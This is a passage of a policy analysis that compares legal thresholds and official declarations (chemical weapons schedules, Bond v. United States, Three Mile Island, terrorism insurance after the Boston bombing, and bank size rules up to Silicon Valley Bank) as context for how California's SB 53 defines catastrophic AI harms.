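The Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. It did not recommend Russia's, because members disagreed over whether one of its five groups met the criteria for Schedule 1. The OPCW's staff thought it did not. Russia then objected to the decision on the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the decision on Russia's, which sent both proposals to the conference. Russia suggested merging them, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group.

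The conference adopted both together by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). This was the first change to the Schedules since the treaty came into force in 1997, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

That was 826 days after the Salisbury attack. Members took 226 days to make a formal proposal and another 407 to settle the dispute, and the notice and waiting period took the last 193. If nobody had objected to the joint proposal, it would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months sooner. The longest delay came before the attack, since Western governments had left the agents off the list in 1993, 27 years before the change. No amendment procedure can list a danger if the governments that know about it prefer to keep it secret.

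A slow listing also gives a government time to avoid the new duties. Costanzi and Koblentz note that members do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Russia said it was doing so because it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Whatever the motive, Russia would not have to declare the buildings under the new entries if they were gone by June 2020.

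The new list was out of date within 11 weeks. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that he had been poisoned with a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but belonged to neither. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that one of those entries named a single chemical when it could have described a whole family.

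Navalny's poison was still a chemical weapon under Article II, but no one was held accountable under the ban. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used the treaty's procedure to put formal questions to Russia. Kelle recounts that Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. Kelle also points out that family descriptions make a list harder to use as well as harder to evade. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the description, but most of the officials who carry out the treaty are not chemists.

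### The police exception

The treaty's permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas domestically, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers something besides riot control, but the treaty does not specify what. CBW Events describes the ambiguity as deliberate, part of the compromises that negotiators needed to agree on a text.

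The argument is about chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and opioids. A dose that knocks out a gunman can kill a hostage, as happened in the Moscow theatre siege. In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers thought it unlikely that anyone would find a compound with a sufficient margin of safety. Another worry was that a government could develop and stockpile aerosols of these chemicals for its police and later give them to its army.

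Australia, Switzerland and the United States spent years seeking a decision against the aerosol use of central nervous system-acting chemicals for law enforcement. On 1 December 2021 the treaty's members adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which treats such use as inconsistent with the law enforcement exception. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, and Russia and China voted against. The United States acted partly out of concern that Iran and Russia were pursuing the chemicals for offensive use, according to an American compliance report, the *Condition 10(c) report*.

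Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision ran counter to the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. That number is mostly irrelevant, because the decision restricts only one way of using the chemicals and does not affect hospitals or farms. But a police force that wanted to buy a new spray would still have to decide whether the decision covered it.

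Shulgin's legal objection is stronger. The members narrowed an exception without changing its words. Ten countries voted against the proposal, and its 85 supporters were fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members, either of which would have defeated it as an ordinary amendment. The opponents can argue that an "understanding" they rejected does not bind them.

### Bond v. United States

Governments must apply the ban to individuals as well as armies. The United States did so in 1998 with a criminal statute that copies most of Article II. Prosecutors later used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had learned that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband.

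Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread two toxic chemicals on her car, mailbox and doorknob, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Bond v. United States*. Haynes could usually see the chemicals and avoided them. Her only injury was a slight burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with water. After cameras recorded Bond doing this, federal prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

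The statute's literal wording covered Bond, because both chemicals could kill and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. But in June 2014, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court sided with her in *Bond v. United States*.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, started from the principle that the American constitution leaves ordinary crime mainly to the states. The Court therefore does not read a federal law as covering such crime unless Congress has clearly said so. The ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says* quotes Roberts calling Bond's offence a "purely local crime" and an "amateur attempt by a jilted wife" to injure a rival.

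Roberts found the definition of "chemical weapon" ambiguous, partly because it was so broad. Few people would call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon in ordinary speech, and the literal reading would turn a law about chemical warfare into a federal law against poisoning that could count household cleaners as weapons. Pennsylvania could prosecute an assault by itself, and the treaty's aims did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard", a phrase quoted in Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014).

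Justice Scalia replied that the law was broad but clear, and that the term's ordinary meaning was irrelevant because Congress had defined it. He also complained that the majority had made the law unintelligible, since nobody could now tell how serious a poisoning had to be. He would still have ruled for Bond, because he thought the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish a local assault just because a treaty dealt with the subject. A comment from Marquette University Law School accepted his argument that the broad definition was itself the clear statement the majority had asked for.

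Scalia seems right about the text. The general purpose criterion is broad by design, and a court that treats its breadth as a sign of confusion has misunderstood how it works. But the majority was responding to a real defect in the statute. Article II has no lower limit on harm because its drafters were mainly thinking of war between states, rather than one person putting chemicals on another's doorknob. Congress applied the same words to everyone in the country without adding a minimum level of harm. For crimes on American soil, it also did not require the kind of link to interstate commerce that the WMD statute requires.

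Roberts left the law in place for assassination and terrorism, so it would still cover an attack like the one in Salisbury. For lesser poisonings, prosecutors and defendants have to guess whether it applies. If a definition reaches trivial cases, courts may narrow it, and the drafter cannot control where they set the new limit.

### "Chemical weapon" in SB 53

California's SB 53 lists expert-level help in creating or releasing a "chemical weapon" as one route to catastrophe, but does not define the term. A court would have to take a definition from elsewhere, and at least three are available. It could use Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any toxic chemical qualifies if it is intended for a prohibited purpose, or the federal statute as narrowed in *Bond*. It could also use California's anti-terrorism law, which gives an open-ended list of "chemical warfare agents"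 and deals separately with industrial chemicals released as weapons.

Article II is probably the best fit. The *Bond* majority read a federal law narrowly to protect the states, and that concern does not arise when a state legislates for itself. SB 53's harm threshold also excludes minor injuries like the thumb burn in *Bond*, so a court would have less reason to look for a narrower meaning.

For developers, though, Article II would be the hardest of the three to apply. A company can train a model to refuse questions about listed chemicals, but it cannot see why a user is asking about chlorine, and the same answer may go to a waterworks engineer and to somebody planning an attack. If the attacker released the gas in a railway station and injured 60 people, the gas would be a chemical weapon under Article II. A court that reserved the term for military nerve agents and similar agents would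 find that the clause did not cover the attack, however many people it hurt.

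## Casualty counts and official declarations: Three Mile Island and the Boston Marathon bombing

The Pentagon defined weapons of mass destruction as weapons capable of "mass casualties" but didn't give a number. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that no federal agency had defined mass casualties. The Department of Health and Human Services has used 1,000 without explaining why. Terrorism scholars used 100 and later 25. Giving researchers more attacks to study is not a reason for legislators to adopt a lower number.

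Cameron (2000) limited the term "mass-destructive weapons" to those capable of causing mass casualties, and called this arguably the only workable definition. Applying it still requires deciding how many casualties count as mass casualties.

A 1999 FBI statement reprinted in the University of Vermont's *WMD* avoids a number and sets the threshold at the point where the consequences of a weapon's release "overwhelm local responders". This makes sense for deciding when to send federal help, but it is an odd way to define a weapon. The same bomb could qualify in a rural county with one small hospital but not in a big city, and it could stop qualifying if a town hired more paramedics. The Boston Marathon bombs went off near several major trauma hospitals, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived.

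Another approach, the Mass Destruction Index, divides an attack's casualties by the area it affected. For the same number of casualties, a smaller area gives a higher score, so whoever calculates the index can change the result by moving the boundary. The rough figures here count only deaths. The atomic bomb killed up to 140,000 people in Hiroshima and destroyed about 12 square kilometres, which gives roughly 12,000 deaths per square kilometre. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people over 41 square kilometres, or about 2,400 per square kilometre. The attack on the World Trade Center killed about 2,750 people on a 16-acre site, or more than 40,000 per square kilometre, over three times the figure for Hiroshima. A germ that killed a million people across the whole United States would score about 0.1.

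China's national plan for natural disaster relief has four tiers. The lowest starts at 20 people dead or missing in one province, and the others start at 50, 100 and 200. A disaster can also reach a tier based on the number of people displaced or homes destroyed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares the top tier with SB 53, but the match is loose, since sixty deaths would exceed California's threshold and reach only the second-lowest Chinese tier. The Chinese plan also lets officials relax the figures for poor or remote areas with little capacity to cope, so it combines a count with something like the FBI's test.

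### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

Under the Chinese plan, officials have to decide that a disaster has reached a tier before the response begins. American nuclear law has a similar step. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, makes it easier to sue after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether one has happened, and no court can review its decision.

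The Act requires both a substantial release of radiation beyond the plant's site and substantial damage there. The commission's regulations, which date from 1968, put numbers on each part. The release is substantial if it meets either of these tests:

- Somebody offsite received, or could have received, a dose above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans get about a third of a rem a year from natural sources.)
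- Radioactive material contaminated at least 100 square metres of offsite property above set levels.

The damage is substantial if it meets any one of three tests:

- Five or more people offsite died or went to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person suffered at least $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffered at least $5 million.
- Fifty or more people each suffered at least $5,000 of damage, and the total was at least $1 million.

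These tests are more carefully designed than SB 53's. The dollar tests cover the ruin of a single factory as well as smaller losses across a town, and can include the cost of protective measures such as evacuation. The dose test also covers exposure that people narrowly escaped.

The NRC first had to apply the criteria to a major accident after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The governor advised some people living within five miles to leave. In the notice that opened its inquiry, the NRC called the accident the most serious to date at a licensed American plant.

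A staff panel then estimated how much radiation people outside the plant could have received. Its most extreme scenario assumed that a person moved around throughout the accident to stay wherever radiation was highest. The panel also added a wide margin for measurement error. Even so, upper estimates based on actual measurements were a factor of 14 below the whole-body limit and less than a factor of two below the skin limit. The highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem.

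Lawyers for local residents proposed a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site throughout the roughly six weeks of iodine releases. They argued that this child's thyroid dose would have reached the limit. The commission replied that the scenario was too unrealistic to use. The dispute was about the phrase "could have been" exposed, which works as a standard, even though the dose limits look like pure rules in Kaplow's sense. The commission also treated the numerical limits as a guide. Because measurements were uncertain, it would have accepted any reasonable estimate in the tens of rem.

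On 16 April 1980 the NRC (1980) ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, though it conceded that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance". The release was too small to meet the definition, so the commission did not need to make a finding about damage, and it said that making one would have been almost impossible anyway. The residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, all of which are hard to estimate before a trial. It was also unclear whether Congress meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release.

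The drafters had assumed that any accident causing substantial damage would almost automatically involve a substantial release. Three Mile Island showed that an accident could wreck a reactor and lead nearby residents to evacuate while releasing little radiation. The commission said that an even worse accident could cause heavy losses through a widespread evacuation and still release too little radiation to meet the first test.

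If the commission had declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, people suing over the accident would not have had to prove that the plant's owner or anyone else was negligent. The defendants could not have argued that a claimant had contributed to the injury, and claimants would have had more time to sue. The $500 million in insurance and government money for paying claims was available with or without a declaration.

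Even with a declaration, claimants would still have had to show that the accident caused their losses. About 2,000 injury claims later failed in federal court, largely because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received enough radiation to make them ill, and those claims would probably have failed after a declaration too. A declaration would have most helped people whose losses plainly came from the accident but who could not easily prove negligence.

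The commission acknowledged reservations about its criteria and was already working on new rules. One commissioner thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses. In July 1979 the campaign group Public Citizen and an allied project had petitioned on behalf of residents for a declaration and for better criteria. In 2000 the commission's staff recommended denying the petition and withdrawing the proposed changes, according to an NRC staff paper. The commission denied the petition that year, and Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticized the decision. By then prices had risen about fivefold since 1968, so the damage tests had become much easier to meet in real terms. The dose limits had not changed, and an accident still had to meet both parts of the criteria.

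### Terrorism insurance after Boston

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and developers without cover struggled to get mortgages. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and provides federal help with the largest losses. This help is available only after the Secretary of the Treasury certifies an event as an "act of terrorism".

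GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) sets out the two tests for certification. The event must be a violent or dangerous act by people trying to coerce the American public or government, and it must cause more than $5 million of losses in certain kinds of commercial insurance. Even when an event meets both tests, the secretary doesn't have to certify it, and the Act bars courts from reviewing the choice. The nuclear rules leave less discretion, since under them the commission "will" find a release or damage substantial when the criteria are met.

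Even after an attack is certified, the federal government pays only if insured losses exceed a second threshold, now $200 million, and only after each insurer has paid a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's relevant premiums. It then covers 80 percent of that insurer's remaining losses. An attack that caused $50 million in insured losses could therefore be certified as terrorism without costing the Treasury anything. Certification would still matter to businesses, because coverage under many insurance policies depends on it.

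The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 was the obvious candidate for a first certification. President Obama called it an act of terror the next day, and prosecutors charged the surviving bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. The Treasury never certified it. In September 2014 a spokesperson said that the secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism under the Act. A Boston lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) pointed out that this could mean the secretary had not yet made a determination. WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, reported that the Treasury had reviewed the bombing, which sounds more like a refusal to certify it.

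Low insured losses probably explain why the bombing was not certified. InsureReinsure cites a report by the state's insurance commissioner that put property and casualty claims at $1.9 million by April 2014, and Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* gives a figure of about $2.5 million. Both figures are below the Act's minimum, so the secretary could not have certified the bombing, whatever the bombers' motives. Claims Journal (2023) reports projected health care costs of about $22.8 million for 1,702 people, more than four times the minimum, but ordinary health insurance does not count toward it. The Act also has no casualty threshold, so the three deaths and hundreds of injuries mattered only if they led to claims on the kinds of insurance that do count.

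Businesses without terrorism cover benefited because the bombing was not certified as an act of terrorism. Standard commercial policies generally exclude certified acts, so certification could have let insurers refuse these businesses' claims, as risk managers noted in Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015). Eamon Kelly, a lawyer quoted by Risk & Insurance, called the outcome a win for policyholders, especially small businesses.

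Some businesses that lost money had bought terrorism cover. According to WGBH, one owner claimed $9,000 under his, but the insurer refused because nobody had certified the attack, and he then cancelled the cover. Not every policy required certification, so a business's position depended on the exact wording of its policy. In this case, a $9,000 claim was decided by a certification definition that Congress wrote for sharing very large losses with the government.

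Insurers told GAO that they saw the bombing as clearly terrorism, and that the Treasury had never said whether it was reviewing the attack or why it had not certified it. Most of those GAO interviewed said that if the Treasury were similarly silent after another attack, they could be unsure which claims to pay and risk breaking state laws or their own contracts. GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security, which the Treasury has to consult, understood its role in the process differently from the Treasury. The Treasury agreed to GAO's recommendations, which included announcing when it is considering a review.

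The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program was due to expire at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years and raise the certification floor from $5 million to $10 million from 2029, as ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports. If inflation runs at about 3 percent a year, $10 million in 2029 will be worth roughly what $5 million was in 2002, so the increase would mostly offset inflation rather than change policy.

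The House bill also dealt with the Treasury's silence. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that an earlier version required the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that the certification process had begun, and to decide within 90 days of the announcement. The House then loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request, according to the American Public Power Association. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* reports that in the version that passed the House, the 30 days run from the start of the Treasury's review. If so, the bill had a serious weakness, because a secretary who never opened a review would never have to announce anything. Boston's businesses would have been no better informed under that rule.

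The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differed, so one chamber would have to accept the other's version or both would have to compromise (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Newsroom America reported that House leaders had scheduled a vote for the week of 7 December on a bill with the same title as the Senate's. The Treasury had still never certified an act of terrorism.

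### Numbers and officials

SB 53 has no equivalent of the Treasury secretary, so a developer's duty to report an incident begins without any official declaration. That saves time, but the company with the most to lose is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. A bank can easily apply the $10,000 rule for cash deposits because a clerk only has to count the money, whereas a developer may have to work out how much its model contributed to a disaster at another business.

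Even a fixed numerical threshold can be slow to apply. The nuclear panel took about four months to estimate doses, and the insurance losses in Boston were still uncertain a year after the bombing. Deaths can usually be counted faster than financial losses, which is an argument for keeping a casualty threshold in a law that depends on a fast response.

An official declaration gives everyone the same answer. Without one, insurers might each decide for themselves whether an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing was terrorism, and courts might disagree for years. An official can also consider factors that a casualty count doesn't measure, such as whether an attacker meant to coerce the government.

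But officials have reasons to avoid making a declaration. The NRC would have had to announce that a plant it licensed had done substantial harm to the public, and would have taken legal defences away from the industry it regulated. A Treasury secretary who certified the Boston bombing could have made shopkeepers without terrorism insurance lose their claims a few weeks after the attack. Doing nothing is safer for officials, particularly when the law sets no deadline and courts cannot review the result. The people who lose from this inaction may not know that a decision is pending.

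Three Mile Island and the Boston bombing both fell short of the numerical thresholds, so it would be too cynical to blame these incentives for the outcomes. They better explain why the Treasury didn't say that Boston fell short, when one sentence about the $5 million floor would have ended most of the confusion.

A drafter could make silence count as approval, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for recommended changes to its Schedules. A terrorism insurance law could treat an attack as certified once losses passed the $5 million floor, unless the secretary published a reason for refusing within a fixed time. Someone would still have to decide which events the rule covers. Otherwise, the Treasury would have to explain in writing why each warehouse fire that caused $5 million of damage was not terrorism. The rule could apply only after a criminal charge of terrorism, but that would exclude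 attacks in which all the attackers died.

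## Systemic risk in banking: size thresholds from 2010 to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Under American banking law, stricter rules apply automatically once a bank reaches a certain size, without an official having to declare it dangerous. Size is a proxy for systemic risk, which in banking means the risk that one failure damages the whole financial system. (The EU's AI Act gives the phrase a different meaning.) The risk a bank poses depends on who has lent it money and how quickly those lenders might panic. Nobody can measure this well in advance, but a bank's total assets, meaning the loans, securities and other things it owns, appear on its balance sheet.

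### The $50 billion line

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* describes the problem of firms that were "too big to fail", whose collapse could cause so much instability that the government stepped in to prevent it. Section 165 of the Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to impose stricter standards on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. A bank holding company is a parent company that owns a bank, and most large American banks have one.

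A company above the size threshold had to hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a wave of withdrawals. Each year the Fed modeled whether the company could get through a severe recession. The company also had to write a "living will", a plan for winding itself up without a rescue. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* lists further duties, such as employing a chief risk officer and limiting how much the company could lose if another firm defaulted.

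The drafters seem to have picked $50 billion as a cautious round number. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy set off the worst of the crisis, had $639 billion in assets. Investors might have taken a short list of giants as naming the firms that the government would rescue, and lent to them too cheaply. A low threshold had the clear advantage of giving investors much less indication of which firms would be rescued, because it also covered ordinary regional banks.

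The threshold's breadth also made it hard to defend as a measure of systemic risk. Kini (2015), a banking lawyer, told a House committee that the stricter tier was meant for firms whose stress or failure could threaten the financial system or the whole economy. It was doubtful that a regional lender with $60 billion in assets and a simple business fit that description.

### Bunching below the thresholds

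Dodd-Frank set another threshold at $10 billion in assets. A bank that crossed it had to run its own annual stress tests, came under the supervision of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and lost part of its income from debit card fees. Many more banks are near this size than near $50 billion, so economists have better data on the effects of the lower threshold.

Researchers look for gaming by counting banks. Small banks outnumber big ones, so the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If a threshold makes growth costly, some banks will stop just short of it, leaving too many banks just below the threshold and too few just above it. Researchers can fit a smooth curve to the banks well away from the threshold and compare it with the actual count nearby. If the curve predicted 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and there were 26, the excess would be six.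 Growth is usually profitable, so a bank that stops growing presumably expects the rules to cost more than the growth would earn.

Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, found that banks were avoiding crossing the $10 billion threshold. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that investors' reactions implied they expected higher net costs for banks above the Act's thresholds. Banks just below those thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. Near $10 billion, they limited their growth mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and their return on assets fell while they delayed crossing. Those that crossed often did so by buying another bank.

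Evidence of bunching at the higher thresholds was thin until regulators changed them. In 2016, Liberty Street Economics reported only anecdotes about banks staying just below $50 billion and $250 billion, because so few banks were close to either threshold. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in a study for the Cleveland Fed, examined the years 2016 to 2023, when regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold with a series of thresholds. Bunching below $50 billion shrank, and banks bunched below two of the new thresholds, $100 billion and $250 billion. This pattern is hard to explain by slow growth among banks of a certain size. But only a few dozen American banks are this large, and a surge in deposits during the pandemic enlarged many of them in the middle of the period.

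Economists have also used the pile-ups to estimate what Dodd-Frank cost banks. Their estimates are substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own. Banks have a reason to exaggerate when a researcher asks them about regulation, but much less reason to give up profits.

A cluster of banks just below a threshold doesn't show which rule they were avoiding. Several rules began at $10 billion, including a cap on debit card fees that has nothing to do with financial stability. LexBlog describes significant bunching at $250 million, where a law on lending to local communities became stricter. Banks may also be waiting for a merger big enough to make crossing the threshold worthwhile, as Liberty Street Economics suggested, in which case the threshold only delays their growth.

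Banks that stay just below a size threshold are not always gaming the rule. If size itself makes a bank dangerous, a bank that stays smaller is doing what Congress wanted. Zions, a Utah bank with about $65 billion in assets, is a clearer example of avoidance. In 2017 it announced that it would merge its holding company into its bank. Section 165 covers holding companies, so the merger offered a way out of the stricter rules without shrinking. Zions needed the agreement of a council of regulators, which came in 2018, but by then Congress had raised the threshold far above the bank's size.

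### The 2018 law

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 freed most banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter regime. The standards still applied automatically to banks with $250 billion or more. For banks in between, the Fed could decide which standards to apply. In 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories with increasingly heavy duties, an approach regulators call "tailoring".

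Supporters of higher thresholds thought size was too crude a proxy. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that assets are only a rough guide to a bank's complexity and its links with other firms. It also objects to cliffs, where a bank that grows from $10 billion to $10.1 billion suddenly faces new fixed costs, and says that any threshold gives companies something to lobby over. The 2019 categories reduced these jumps in cost, but they also created more thresholds for banks to stay below, as Siedlarek and Wang's results suggest.

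Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, replied that the jump in requirements at $50 billion was smaller than it looked. The original Act already let the Fed vary its standards, and the Fed did not treat all banks above the threshold alike. If its requirements for a $60 billion bank were still too heavy, it could have relaxed many of them without a new law.

Inflation and economic growth explain little of Congress's fivefold increase in the automatic threshold, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Prices rose by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified a threshold of about $58 billion. Allowing for economic growth as well would have raised it to about $69 billion. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of bank regulation, had suggested $100 billion in 2014.

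### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as technology start-ups deposited money raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. When the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, customers rushed to withdraw their money.

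Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. It had about $209 billion in assets, more than four times the $50 billion threshold set in 2010 but less than the $250 billion threshold that replaced it in 2018.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally has to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, so customers with uninsured deposits can lose money. The law allows an exception when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend the exception, and the Treasury secretary decides after consulting the president. On Sunday 12 March 2023, officials used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. Regulators closed Signature, which had about $110 billion in assets, that same day.

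Officials treated the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as systemic, although both banks were below the size threshold at which section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act applies automatically. Lowering the threshold would not have brought Signature under section 165, because the bank had no holding company.

In April the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review found that SVB's managers had failed to control the bank's risks, and that Fed supervisors had underestimated its problems and had not made it fix the ones they found. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The last of the review's four main findings, reproduced by the American Action Forum, was that tailoring and a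 change in supervisory policy had also impeded supervision.

Barr said that the higher requirements SVB would have faced without the looser rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023) but would probably have made it more resilient. The Fed estimated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the earlier, stricter liquidity requirement in December 2022. An extra stress test might have helped less, since the Fed's 2022 test assumed that interest rates would fall, and SVB got into trouble because they rose.

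Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors were at fault, and the Fed's inspector general partly supports them. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general blamed tailoring for reduced supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. SVB was in that range until 2020, so that period includes the start of its rapid growth.

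Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Barr's review had been quick, internal and limited in scope. In a July 2026 letter, the Senate Banking Committee objected that at least three government reviews had already examined the failure, so another might waste money. Starling's first conclusions, which Bowman announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, that examiners felt it was personally safer to do nothing than to make a mistake, and that tailoring had not caused the delays. A second interim review found that supervisors had in fact taken substantial action, but that it hadn't worked. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*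 (2026), that review blamed the division of authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks.

Each review supported the position of the official in charge of it. Barr wanted tougher rules for more banks, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Unflinching’ Fed panel report reveals causes of Silicon Valley Bank’s downfall*. Bowman had voted for the looser rules, as a February letter from the Senate Banking Committee pointed out. The Fed did not release Starling's full report in September, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history.

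Even if Starling is right about the delays, the threshold still mattered because tailoring lowered the capital and easily sold assets that SVB had to hold, and those requirements apply whether or not an examiner is willing to act. Since automatic rules are most useful when officials hesitate, Starling's description of examiners who were afraid to act partly supports a lower threshold.

The Fed now plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Six banks could benefit, and American Express and Deutsche Bank's American business would be among those that benefit most, according to *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026).

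Bowman argued for the change in testimony covered by EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), saying that fixed dollar limits become more burdensome as prices rise and the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size and risk stay the same. The Fed is drafting a proposal to adjust the limits in its own regulations every five years for inflation and economic growth. There are many bank thresholds to maintain because legislators and regulators have set them one law at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* lists thresholds at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion, among others.

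### MetLife and designation by judgement

For financial firms that aren't banks, such as insurers, Dodd-Frank relies on official judgement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can put such a firm under Fed supervision if its distress or activities could threaten financial stability. In 2012, the council adopted a rule setting out its procedure (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2023). An initial screen picked out companies with at least $50 billion in assets and one other warning sign, such as heavy borrowing. The council then studied those companies in two stages.

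The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four firms as systemically important in 2013 and 2014. The last was MetLife, an insurer with about $900 billion in assets. MetLife sued, and a federal judge overturned its designation on 30 March 2016. The judge found that the council had assumed MetLife was already in financial trouble, although its guidance said it would consider how likely a company was to get into trouble. The judge also found that the council had not properly estimated the damage to other firms, and that it should have considered what designation would cost MetLife.

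The likelihood of any rare disaster is hard to estimate. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a healthy insurer is to collapse, so a council that has to show this likelihood may not designate a firm until the firm is visibly in trouble. A size threshold would have covered MetLife without an argument over how likely it was to collapse, but it would have treated an insurer like a bank, even though policyholders usually can't withdraw their money overnight as SVB's customers did.

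The Financial Stability Oversight Council studied MetLife for more than a year before designating it systemically important. Officials took two days to decide that Silicon Valley Bank's failure was systemic. The evidence was obvious by then, but it was too late to make the bank hold more capital, and officials could only protect its depositors.

The government dropped its appeal in the MetLife case in January 2018, and by October the council had released the other three firms. The council's 2019 guidance required it to weigh costs and benefits and to assess a firm's likelihood of distress. The judge had faulted it for skipping both steps with MetLife. The council would also look first at risky activities across the market, and designate a single firm only if that approach could not deal with the risk. In 2023, under President Biden, it replaced this guidance and made designation easier.

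In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of its 2019 guidance on designating nonbank financial companies, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The proposal, *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would change how the council interprets the Dodd-Frank Act but not the Act's text. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council should concentrate on activities "rather than single out individual firms", as quoted in CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026). In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects a longer and narrower path to designation.

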